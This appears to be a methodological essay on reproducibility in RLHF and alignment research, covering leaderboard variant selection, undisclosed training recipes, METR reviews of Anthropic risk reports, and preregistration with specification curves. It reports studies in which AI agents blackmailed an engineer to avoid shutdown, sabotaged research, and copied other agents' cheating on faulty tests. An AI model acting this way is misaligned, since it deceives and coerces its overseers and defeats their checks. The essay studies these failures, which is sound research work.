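*Why2Speak* (2026) gives the clearest example of how much results can vary between training runs. It trained a model three times with each of two reward objectives. On a measure of behavioral dependence, the first objective scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the second scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Every result, including the negative one, was statistically significant against that run's own controls. The second objective has the higher average, but if only one run of each were compared, the first would score higher in two of the nine possible pairs and tie in one.

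Because retraining takes a lot of compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This variation helps show whether the best checkpoint's lead over the others is more than noise. Measuring a single run may not reveal the seed's effect on the whole run.

### Twenty-seven private variants

A company that tests many models and publishes one score is selecting results in the same way as a researcher who runs many seeds and reports one. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompt, asks which is better, and converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test unreleased models there and publish only the score of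 the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, though the count is approximate because they identified the variants by asking each model who had made it. They disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To test the effect of selection, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

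LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants gave a benefit of around 11 points after 3,000 votes, which shrank as new votes arrived. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that Singh and colleagues' simulation method confused finding a variant that really is better, which is what a benchmark is for, with finding one that got a lucky score.

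The operators are right about how much a score can gain by luck. Messing independently estimates that, with a typical number of human votes, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points, which is close to their figure. Their argument about the identical copies is less convincing. The 17-point gap is within the noise, but a company can exploit that noise if it may choose which score to publish. Fresh votes remove only the luck, so ranking one company's best of 27 variants against another's only model still compares unequal tuning budgets.

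Llama 4 raised a separate problem because the version tested was not the model Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would have measured that version more precisely, but not the released model. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants. Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, but does not require companies to publish how many variants they tried.

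Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators object that the result does not apply to their leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model as the judge. The objection is fair, but many RLHF papers report results on Arena-Hard, and the experiment shows how much training on data similar to the benchmark can raise such results.

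Those papers cannot use the operators' main defense, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard never receive fresh votes. A variant that happens to suit the judge keeps its advantage however often someone repeats the evaluation. Messing estimates that with a single judge and a single prompt, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain 41 points on the Arena scale, about four times as much as with human votes. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut the gain to 7 points.

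## Models whose training recipe is not published

The researchers who rebuilt OpenAI's summarization work had a detailed paper, the human comparisons and part of the code. Outsiders have much less information about today's leading commercial models. Developers usually release each model with a system card, which describes how the finished model did in tests of ability and safety but seldom gives enough detail for anyone to repeat the training.

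Tests of a model can be informative even when its training recipe is not published. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, cites a result from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is a concern because people who monitor models often rely on reading that reasoning. Someone with access to the models could run a similar comparison, but they could not tell from the result whether the change came from the data, the rewards, the KL penalty or something else.

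### Disclosure scores and open recipes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an index that scores AI developers, gives the average company 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be because the index added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and what happens to their models after release. They were more willing to publish the results of capability and risk tests, though often with little detail about the methods.

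Companies differ a lot in how much they disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine on the part that covers how a model is built. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised questions, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The index scores cover far more than post-training, so they are only a rough guide to whether a reader could find out, for example, how a company normalized its rewards.

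By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI published the weights, training data and code for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Even an open recipe is incomplete, because the final settings don't describe the many experiments that led to them. But anyone who doubts a setting can change it and train again.

### Training Claude on dilemmas and on advice

Anthropic often publishes only part of the training recipe in its alignment research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data in detail but gives little information about the training runs. The researchers were trying to fix a problem that Anthropic had reported the year before. In fictional scenarios, models working as agents sometimes did something plainly unethical to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such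 tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

Most of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of the model using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from web text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

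The researchers first trained on cases like the test. They had Claude write similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned on those. For a second version, they gave the model instructions about ethics while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instructions before training. These answers explained the model's values more often. In a third data set, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant gave advice, so the AI faced no dilemmas itself.

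| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in test-like dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the last figure as zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.

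Most of the benefit of the advice data came from having Claude rewrite each drafted answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A team that knew only that Anthropic had trained Claude to give ethical advice could easily have left this step out and concluded that the method doesn't work.

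Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In an experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Separately, they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the chats for reinforcement learning. In the introduction, they credit the tools with a substantial reduction in misbehavior, but in the results section they describe a "small but significant" increase in how fast the model improved. Because they added the tools and the new instructions together, it isn't clear which helped.

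### A better test score without better audits

Training on the test-like dilemmas had lowered the test score to about 1%, but it did not reduce misbehavior in a broader set of automated audits. Training on the advice data gave the best overall result in those audits.

A test is useful as a sample of the situations a model might meet, and training on close copies of the test makes it a poor sample. Suppose a fraction $q$ of those situations resemble the test. The overall rate of misbehavior is

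$$R = q\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{other}}.$$

If $q$ is 1% and the model misbehaves in 22% of test-like situations and 5% of others, then $R$ is 5.17%. Training that lowers the 22% to 1% and leaves the 5% unchanged reduces $R$ only to 4.96%. Misbehavior falls by 95% on the test but by only about 4% overall. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it.

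They explain the advice data's results by saying that it teaches reasons, which apply in more situations than a pattern of refusals does. That is plausible, and the effect of the rewriting step supports it, but the difference in the audits may have other causes. The largest set of dilemmas had 28 times as many tokens as the advice set, so unless they adjusted the batch size or number of passes, the model also got about 28 times as much training on it. Extra training on one narrow kind of text could have side effects. They repeated some of the test measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each data set and got similar results, but this does not equalize the number of tokens.

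Readers would need the training settings to look into this. *Teaching Claude Why* reports:

- the starting models and the order of the training stages
- the size of the main data sets and the rules for filtering them
- the steps for generating the data, with the full text of several prompts
- that extended thinking was off in the dilemma and advice data.

The paper by Kutasov and colleagues does not give a learning rate, a batch size, the number of passes over the data or the number of training runs. For the reinforcement learning experiments, it also leaves out the algorithm and the KL penalty. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other organizations may find that undocumented details matter.

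Kutasov and colleagues report only part of their tuning budget. They list eight versions of the temporary instructions, the best of which scored 12 points higher than having none. If all eight were equally good, the best would lead by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, so luck alone would explain the 12 points only if the noise had a standard deviation of more than 8 points. That seems unlikely, but they also say that trying many variants of the data was one of the most important parts of the work, and they don't say how many they tried.

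### Two models with the same score

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which never saw those dilemmas, scored 0% on the same family of tests. A reader with only the scores would think the two models about equally safe. According to Kutasov and colleagues, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. (The models differ in other ways, so the dilemmas may not be the only reason.)

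Each score supports an existence claim about that particular model, and checking it doesn't require the recipe. If a model doesn't misbehave in $n$ independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior in those scenarios is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 clean trials put it under 1%. That calculation is valid for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The tests are even more useful when they find misbehavior, since a single transcript of a model blackmailing someone shows that it can happen.

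The training recipe matters when someone uses the score to predict untested behavior. Knowing whether the training included cases like the test would change how much confidence a sensible reader placed in the 0% score. This affects safety claims more than most, because people who ask whether a model is aligned usually want to know how it behaves beyond three fictional scenarios.

In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is less optimistic than the paper, but the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, and the difference remained in Opus 4.5.

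Training towards a benchmark can produce improvements that extend beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks. The strongest methods also helped on a benchmark kept out of the search, in conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Whether an improvement carries over seems to depend on the training data and method, so outsiders who don't know these can't assume either outcome.

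### What METR could confirm

A company can also show its evidence to a reviewer in confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. One step in the argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, for which Anthropic gives four reasons. Three draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the current models. The fourth is that the training processes behind the current models probably did not produce such misalignment. Anthropic puts less weight on the training than on the tests, calling hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given the training and "unlikely" given the tests.

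METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

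The reviewers could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, and they could read examples omitted from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without independent tests of the models or access to the training runs, they could not check whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

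Their conclusion shows that researchers can assess the risk from a finished model without knowing whether its training worked. If a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whatever its alignment training achieved. This reasoning is not evidence that the training method works, and it will stop applying as models become more capable.

### Reasons for secrecy

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much wider access for this assessment. It reports that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

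A company's reason for not publishing a training recipe is partly commercial and partly about safety, since a company that worries about a race has grounds not to speed up its rivals. This is a strong argument for withholding a new way to make models more capable, but a much weaker one for withholding the learning rate in a fine-tuning experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, from which a rival would learn very little. Kutasov and colleagues also hope that other laboratories will apply similar techniques, and the missing settings would help them do so.

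Redaction can change what readers take away even when every public sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

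### Confidential access

Reviewers' access has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft and let the reviewers interview staff. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

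Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 by committing the company to host outside evaluators who would help assess its training pipelines as well as its finished models. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that six METR staff began working in October with nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. This could fill the gap that the August review left.

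Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also quotes METR's own statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and says an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it can still speak freely. But the objection matters more here than it would for an ordinary review, because readers cannot check the reviewer when the evidence is secret.

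A reviewer could answer several important questions about an alignment result without publishing anything a competitor could use: whether the training data included cases like those in the test, how many versions the team tried, whether it tried as many for the baseline, and whether the analysis followed a plan fixed in advance (preregistration). The answers would let readers put a reasonable amount of trust in a comparative claim, such as the claim that training on advice works better than training on dilemmas like those in the test.

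A confidential review of the training settings is not enough to support a general claim. Other teams have to train with the advice method to learn whether it works with other models, data and learning rates, and a reviewer who has promised to keep the settings secret cannot help them.

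## What preregistration and specification curves would require of an RLHF study

A team that preregisters a study publishes a dated plan of its hypothesis, method and analysis before it sees any results. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper instead of relying on a confidential reviewer. Preregistration makes it harder to pick an analysis because of its result, but it doesn't show what the other defensible analyses would have found. Readers need a specification curve to see that, so a team that wants to support a general claim about RLHF should provide both.

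### Preregistration in machine learning

In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) proposed this combination a year before publishing their multiverse analysis of optimizers. They suggest that researchers register the range of settings they will search and then report results for every reasonable setting in it. Researchers who can't predict a sensible range could register the tuning procedure instead, or run preliminary experiments and label them as exploratory. Bell and Kampman also point out that a registered analysis is only one analysis, so its conclusion may depend on the particular choices in the plan.

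NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) argues that the field mainly rewards papers for beating the previous best score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* (2021) makes the same case. PMLR published the 2020 workshop's papers, on topics such as video generation and matrix completion.

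These workshops tried registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a paper before the authors run the experiments. This removes the incentive to find a positive result, and Bell and Kampman add that early feedback is especially useful when experiments need a lot of computing power. But registered reports need reviewers who are available before the experiments begin, whereas preregistration requires only a dated document. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines now list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, so researchers can submit such papers there after finishing the experiments.

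*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form that would suit RLHF quite well. Before training anything, researchers fill in the first part, which covers the question, data, measure of success and baselines. They can then tune as much as they like. Before they open the test data, they fill in the second part, which covers the final model, its settings and seeds, the computing budget, and any departures from the first part.

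Six PhD students tried the form on the task of predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. One had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, later came to prefer the most common answer, but kept to the mean because of the form. Half of the students said they would respond to a disappointing test score in ways that involved reusing the test data, which would make later scores on it unreliable. The trial was too small to show that preregistration improves published results, but the form did lead the students to settle decisions they would otherwise have left open.

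The NeurIPS checklist (NeurIPS, 2021) requires less, because authors have to disclose their settings but don't have to vary them. The *paper information checklist*, a copy of the form from April 2026, also allows authors to answer "no" if they give a reason, for example that error bars would take too much computation. A team could therefore train each method once, at one value of $\beta$, and still complete the checklist honestly and acceptably.

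### Seventeen experiments on AI agents

A preregistered project by Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, illustrates what a team can fix in advance. It comprised 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to cheat. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the team's shared record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

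Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's code repository. It fixed the design, the sample size, the primary outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a forecast range for each hypothesis. The sample sizes came from simulations based on earlier experiments, and most conditions had 84 agents. Vaid dated and explained any amendments. The forecasts are particularly useful because they let readers see which results surprised the researcher.

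Vaid did not fix every choice from the start. After the first experiment, in which 22% of the cases flagged by the cheating detector were false alarms, Vaid revised the detector. Other models, blind to the experimental condition, also read every flagged program, so the false alarms should not have inflated the counts. Vaid also planned the pooled analysis after the experiments, though before fitting any pooled model. In the main pooled model, the odds of cheating were 119 times higher for agents who saw an accepted cheat. In a second model, they were 63 times higher. Both estimates are very large, but one defensible choice of model changed the result by a factor of almost two.

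Readers cannot check any of this yet, because Vaid will release the protocols only with the published article. Hofman and colleagues suggest using commits to a code repository as a light form of preregistration, but a repository's owner can rewrite its history and set the dates. The dates are therefore convincing only if an outside service recorded them at the time.

Preregistration adds little to the comparison of 94% with 4%, since no sensible analysis would remove that difference. It matters more for a result like the spread of cheating in two kinds of network, where 34% of agents cheated in one and 26% in the other, and Vaid says the design had little power. Most disputed results in RLHF are more like the second result. Getting another data point for them also requires training, whereas Vaid only had to start another session with an existing model.

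### From a claim to 72 specifications

Suppose a team changes PPO to subtract a small length penalty from each reward, and wants to claim that this gives better answers than ordinary PPO.

The team first registers one primary outcome, such as the length-controlled win rate on 800 unused prompts against a fixed set of baseline answers. The plan has to name the judge, its instructions, the sampling temperature and the rule for ties. It should also state how large a gap would matter in practice, such as one percentage point. The reward model's own score would be a poor primary outcome, because PPO can raise it without improving the answers.

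Next, the team lists the choices it will vary, with a reason for each option:

| Choice | Options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $1 \times 10^{-6}$, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | Huang and colleagues used the middle value at three model sizes |
| $\beta$ | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | Published PPO runs use 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Reward normalization | On, off | Three of the five programs that Ivison and colleagues compared normalize rewards |
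| Value clipping | On, off | OpenAI's PPO code clips values, but nobody has settled whether this helps in RLHF |
| KL penalty | K1 in the reward, K3 in the loss | Both trained stably for Shah and colleagues |

This gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 72$ specifications. With three seeds and two methods, the team needs $72 \times 3 \times 2 = 432$ training runs.

Some of these options interact. If the reward scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, then $\beta = 0.05$ with normalized rewards is as strong as $\beta = 0.095$ without normalization, so the team should state $\beta$ relative to the spread of the rewards. The two KL penalties also differ in strength at the same $\beta$, so the team should record how far the model ended up from the reference model in each run. The team also has to specify in the plan whether the program subtracts the length penalty before or after normalizing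 the rewards.

The new method also has its own setting, the size of the length penalty. If the team tried three sizes at every specification, the new method would get 216 specifications and ordinary PPO only 72. It is fairer to choose one size in a pilot study, report the number of pilot runs, and give ordinary PPO the same number.

The grid works because both methods are versions of PPO. If the rival were DPO, reward normalization, value clipping and the placement of the KL penalty would not apply to it, so DPO would have only nine distinct specifications instead of 72. Running each of those eight times would not give DPO a fair tuning budget. The team would have to try more learning rates and vary other choices that matter for DPO, such as the number of passes over the data, then compare the two sets of results as a whole instead of pair by pair.

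### Seeds, stopping and failed runs

A specification curve without repeated seeds mixes the effect of the settings with luck. Suppose that retraining a model moves its score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each gap between two three-seed averages then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.5^2}{3}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}.$$

If the 72 measured gaps have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the real differences between specifications have a standard deviation of only about $\sqrt{1.6^2 - 1.2^2} \approx 1.1$ points. Someone who looked at the curve alone would overestimate how much the settings matter.

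Every run should train for the same number of steps, and researchers should use the same rule to select each checkpoint. Otherwise they can stop one method at its peak and train the other past its peak. The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. A model that has collapsed into nonsense can still answer the prompts, so it stays in the results with whatever score it gets. A run that crashes leaves no model to score, so the team has to decide beforehand what score to record, such as the supervised model's. The team may restart a run after a hardware fault, but not because its reward curve looks bad.

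Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, found that some versions of a popular training setup silently freeze the weights they are supposed to train. PPO still generates answers and computes a loss, but the model never changes. In their test, the reward gain was exactly zero. A team that missed this would conclude that PPO doesn't work, so a check that the weights have changed is worth preregistering.

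Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that showing which combinations fail is a good reason to run a multiverse analysis, because published papers usually leave failures out. The team should release one row for every run, with its settings, seed, software version, final KL divergence, average answer length and score, along with the answers. Anyone who distrusts the judge can then rescore the answers with another one without retraining anything.

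Engineers will also want to know which method is better when both are well tuned. The team can pick each method's best specification on a separate set of prompts. If all the settings are equally good, the best of 72 three-seed averages will be about 2.1 points too high by luck alone, so the team should retrain both chosen specifications with fresh seeds. Five seeds each would add only ten runs. The team then fills in the second part of the form by Hofman and colleagues before opening the test prompts.

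### One test for 72 gaps

With 72 gaps, some will be significant by chance, so the team needs the joint test, with the method labels shuffled on finished runs. Let $d_{s,k}$ be the new method's score minus ordinary PPO's for specification $s$ and seed $k$. The test statistic is the median gap:

$$T = \operatorname{median}_{s}\left(\frac{d_{s,1} + d_{s,2} + d_{s,3}}{3}\right).$$

If the length penalty makes no difference, either run in a pair could equally well have been the "new" one, so $d_{s,k}$ is as likely to be negative as positive. A computer flips the sign of each of the 216 differences at random, recalculates $T$, and repeats this 10,000 times. The one-sided p-value is

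$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } T_{\text{shuffled}} \ge T}{10{,}001}.$$

This takes seconds, but the test treats the 800 prompts as fixed. Averaged over all 72 specifications, the noise from retraining is about $1.2/\sqrt{72} \approx 0.14$ points. If the choice of prompts adds a standard error of one point, and every specification uses the same prompts, more training runs will not reduce that error. A gap of 0.4 points could then pass the test easily and still reverse on new prompts. The team should also resample the prompts, using the saved verdicts, and report an interval that includes both kinds of noise.

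All 432 runs also use the same reward model, so the test can't show whether the result holds for others. To test that, the team would need several reward models and would have to flip the labels of all runs sharing a reward model together. With three reward models, there are only $2^3 = 8$ possible arrangements, so the p-value could not fall below 0.125. With five, there are 32, and the minimum is about 0.03.

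### What 432 runs would cost

Haque and colleagues used PPO to train 15 small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, in about 16 GPU-hours, or a little over one GPU-hour each. At that rate, 432 runs would take about 460 GPU-hours, which is under ten days on the two graphics cards they used. They would cost around $310 at the price Bell and colleagues paid for their optimizer study, about $0.68 an hour. This is a rough estimate, since Haque and colleagues' PPO runs lasted only 250 steps and the larger models must have taken longer than average.

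Scoring 432 models on 800 prompts also takes 345,600 judge verdicts, which might well cost more than training models this small.

Most teams could not run the same design on larger models. With a 13-billion-parameter model and the faster PPO setup of Ivison and colleagues, 432 runs in a row would take 216 days.

The simplest way to reduce compute is to test a random sample of the specifications. Sampling 24 of the 72 requires 144 runs, or about 154 GPU-hours at the small scale. The team should draw the sample so that each learning rate and each $\beta$ appears eight times and each on-or-off option is on in twelve specifications. The sample gives a decent estimate of the typical gap, but only a rough estimate of how often the new method wins. If the new method wins in half of all 72 specifications, its win rate in an ordinary random sample of 24 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage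 points.

If the team can do 192 runs, it could run every specification once with each method and repeat 12 of them with two more seeds to estimate the seed noise. Linde and colleagues recommend another option, a "mini-multiverse" of only the most important choices. They say researchers should preregister which choices those are, since picking them afterwards would be another forking path.

A surrogate model, such as the Gaussian process of Bell and colleagues, can predict results for the specifications that the team doesn't run. The team could run 24 specifications, then use the surrogate to choose 12 more, for a total of 36 specifications and 216 runs. The surrogate's predictions will be poor where a small change in the learning rate makes a run collapse. The plot should therefore distinguish predicted results from measured ones, and the joint test should use only the measured results.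 The test also can't treat the last 12 specifications as a random sample, because the team used the surrogate to choose them.

### Reading a curve with fifteen points

The study by Haque and colleagues is also small enough to practise on. They trained five models on three collections of text (children's stories, encyclopedia articles and news) and compared each model before and after PPO on 200 prompts. The table orders the results as a specification curve would, and the dots on the right replace the curve's lower panel. The win rate is how often the PPO model's answer beats the supervised model's, as estimated from reward scores.

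| Win rate | Model | Stories | Encyclopedia | News | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | Pythia-410M | ● | | | Gain |
| 59.7% | SmolLM2-360M | ● | | | Gain |
| 56.5% | SmolLM2-360M | | ● | | Gain |
| 53.0% | SmolLM2-135M | ● | | | |
| 52.8% | Pythia-160M | ● | | | |
| 50.5% | Pythia-160M | | ● | | |
| 50.3% | SmolLM2-135M | | ● | | |
| 50.0% | SmolLM2-360M | | | ● | |
| 48.6% | Pythia-70M | ● | | | |
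| 48.6% | Pythia-70M | | ● | | |
| 47.1% | SmolLM2-135M | | | ● | |
| 45.9% | Pythia-410M | | | ● | |
| 45.7% | Pythia-70M | | | ● | |
| 45.6% | Pythia-160M | | | ● | |
| 39.9% | Pythia-410M | | ● | | Loss |

The curve's median is 50.0%, so the typical effect of PPO here is about zero. Seven configurations improved and eight got worse, one of them by a negligible amount. Three gains and one loss are statistically significant, compared with fewer than one significant result expected by chance. The smallest of these gains has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correction for 15 tests.

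The dots are more informative than the count because they show that four of the top five results are on stories and that no news result is above 50%. Model size explains less of the variation, since Pythia-410M has both the best and worst results.

Haque and colleagues instead propose that PPO helps only if the supervised model is already fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) below 20, and the reward model can tell good answers from bad. All the sizable gains are below that threshold, but so are three of the five news results, none of which improved. The reward model condition could explain those three, but it has no threshold, so it could explain almost any failure. Haque and colleagues also took the figure of 20 from these same 15 results. Their proposal would be a good hypothesis to preregister and test on a fourth collection of text.

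Haque and colleagues varied the models and the texts but kept nearly all the training settings fixed, so the study is not a full multiverse analysis of PPO. The curve shows where one recipe works, not how much the recipe's details matter. They say that training was stable across a range of learning rates and clipping limits but give no results for those settings. Their intervals reflect variation across the 200 prompts but not across training seeds, so a second run with a different seed could move any of the points. They measured outcomes with a reward model trained on artificially damaged text, without human judgements. The study tested no rival method, so the curve does not support comparisons between methods.

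### A published tuning table

Few papers publish anything close to a full set of runs, but some come closer than others. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compares several defenses, including a KL penalty, against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it harmful in unrelated conversations. The comparisons mostly use supervised fine-tuning.

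Kaczér and colleagues' appendix lists the training settings, the values they tried, and the results for each value. They tried five strengths for the KL penalty, five for each of two other defenses, and four amounts of added safety data. Readers can see that these defenses received similar amounts of tuning, and can disagree with the final choices, which Kaczér and colleagues made by weighing several measures. Preregistration would have required them to state a rule for making those choices in advance.

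The value of such a table is clearest in a small experiment with GRPO on school mathematics. The main text reports the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ and describes its effect on learning as modest. The appendix has the rest:

| $\beta$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% |

Before any training, the model scored 66.3%, so training with the strongest penalty lowered its score. These scores are averages over three seeds, but most of the others come from a single run. The test used all 1,319 questions according to the appendix text, but 100 according to the tables. The tables show how sensitive each defense is to its own strength, but not whether the comparison would hold under a different learning rate, because every run used the same one.

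### Exploratory work and padded curves

Some researchers doubt that preregistration suits work on methods, since people often tune a model because they can't predict what will work. Bell and Kampman acknowledge this debate. A team doesn't have to preregister exploration, and registering every experiment behind a model like Tülu 3 would be pointless. The team should write its plan when it stops looking for a good method and starts to claim that it has found one. The earlier experiments still count towards its tuning budget, so it should report how many there were.

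A team can also make its method look better by adding bad settings to the curve. Suppose the new method leads ordinary PPO by 0.5 points at two of the three learning rates, and PPO collapses at the third and trails by 20. The average gap is then 7 points, although no competent engineer would use the third learning rate. The median gap is still 0.5, which is a good reason to use the median in the test, but enough bad settings could move it too.

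Pilot runs offer some protection against padding the specification curve with bad settings. Before anyone has seen the main results, the plan could exclude any learning rate at which either method fails to beat the supervised model in the pilot. This loses some information, because a method that tolerates a poor learning rate has an advantage for people who can't tune it, so the excluded settings should appear in a separate plot. Padding also doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods' best specifications, because that comparison leaves out the bad settings.

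### From small models to large ones

Most teams can afford to run a multiverse only on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones. Kaczér and colleagues' results illustrate this risk. They repeated their main experiments at 32 billion parameters with the settings they had chosen at 7 billion. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers to general questions under their best method, which mixes selected safety data into the training, and under a simpler one, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.

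| Training data | Safety data, 7B | Evil prompt, 7B | Safety data, 32B | Evil prompt, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 16.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Medical | 1.5% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Security | 1.3% | 17.9% | 5.7% | 6.3% |

At 7 billion parameters, safety data worked much better than the evil prompt on all four data sets. At 32 billion, the two methods were close on three of them, and the evil prompt did better on the medical data. Increasing the safety data from 5% to 50% restored much of its benefit, so the best setting had changed with model size. Each result comes from a single run, but the change is large.

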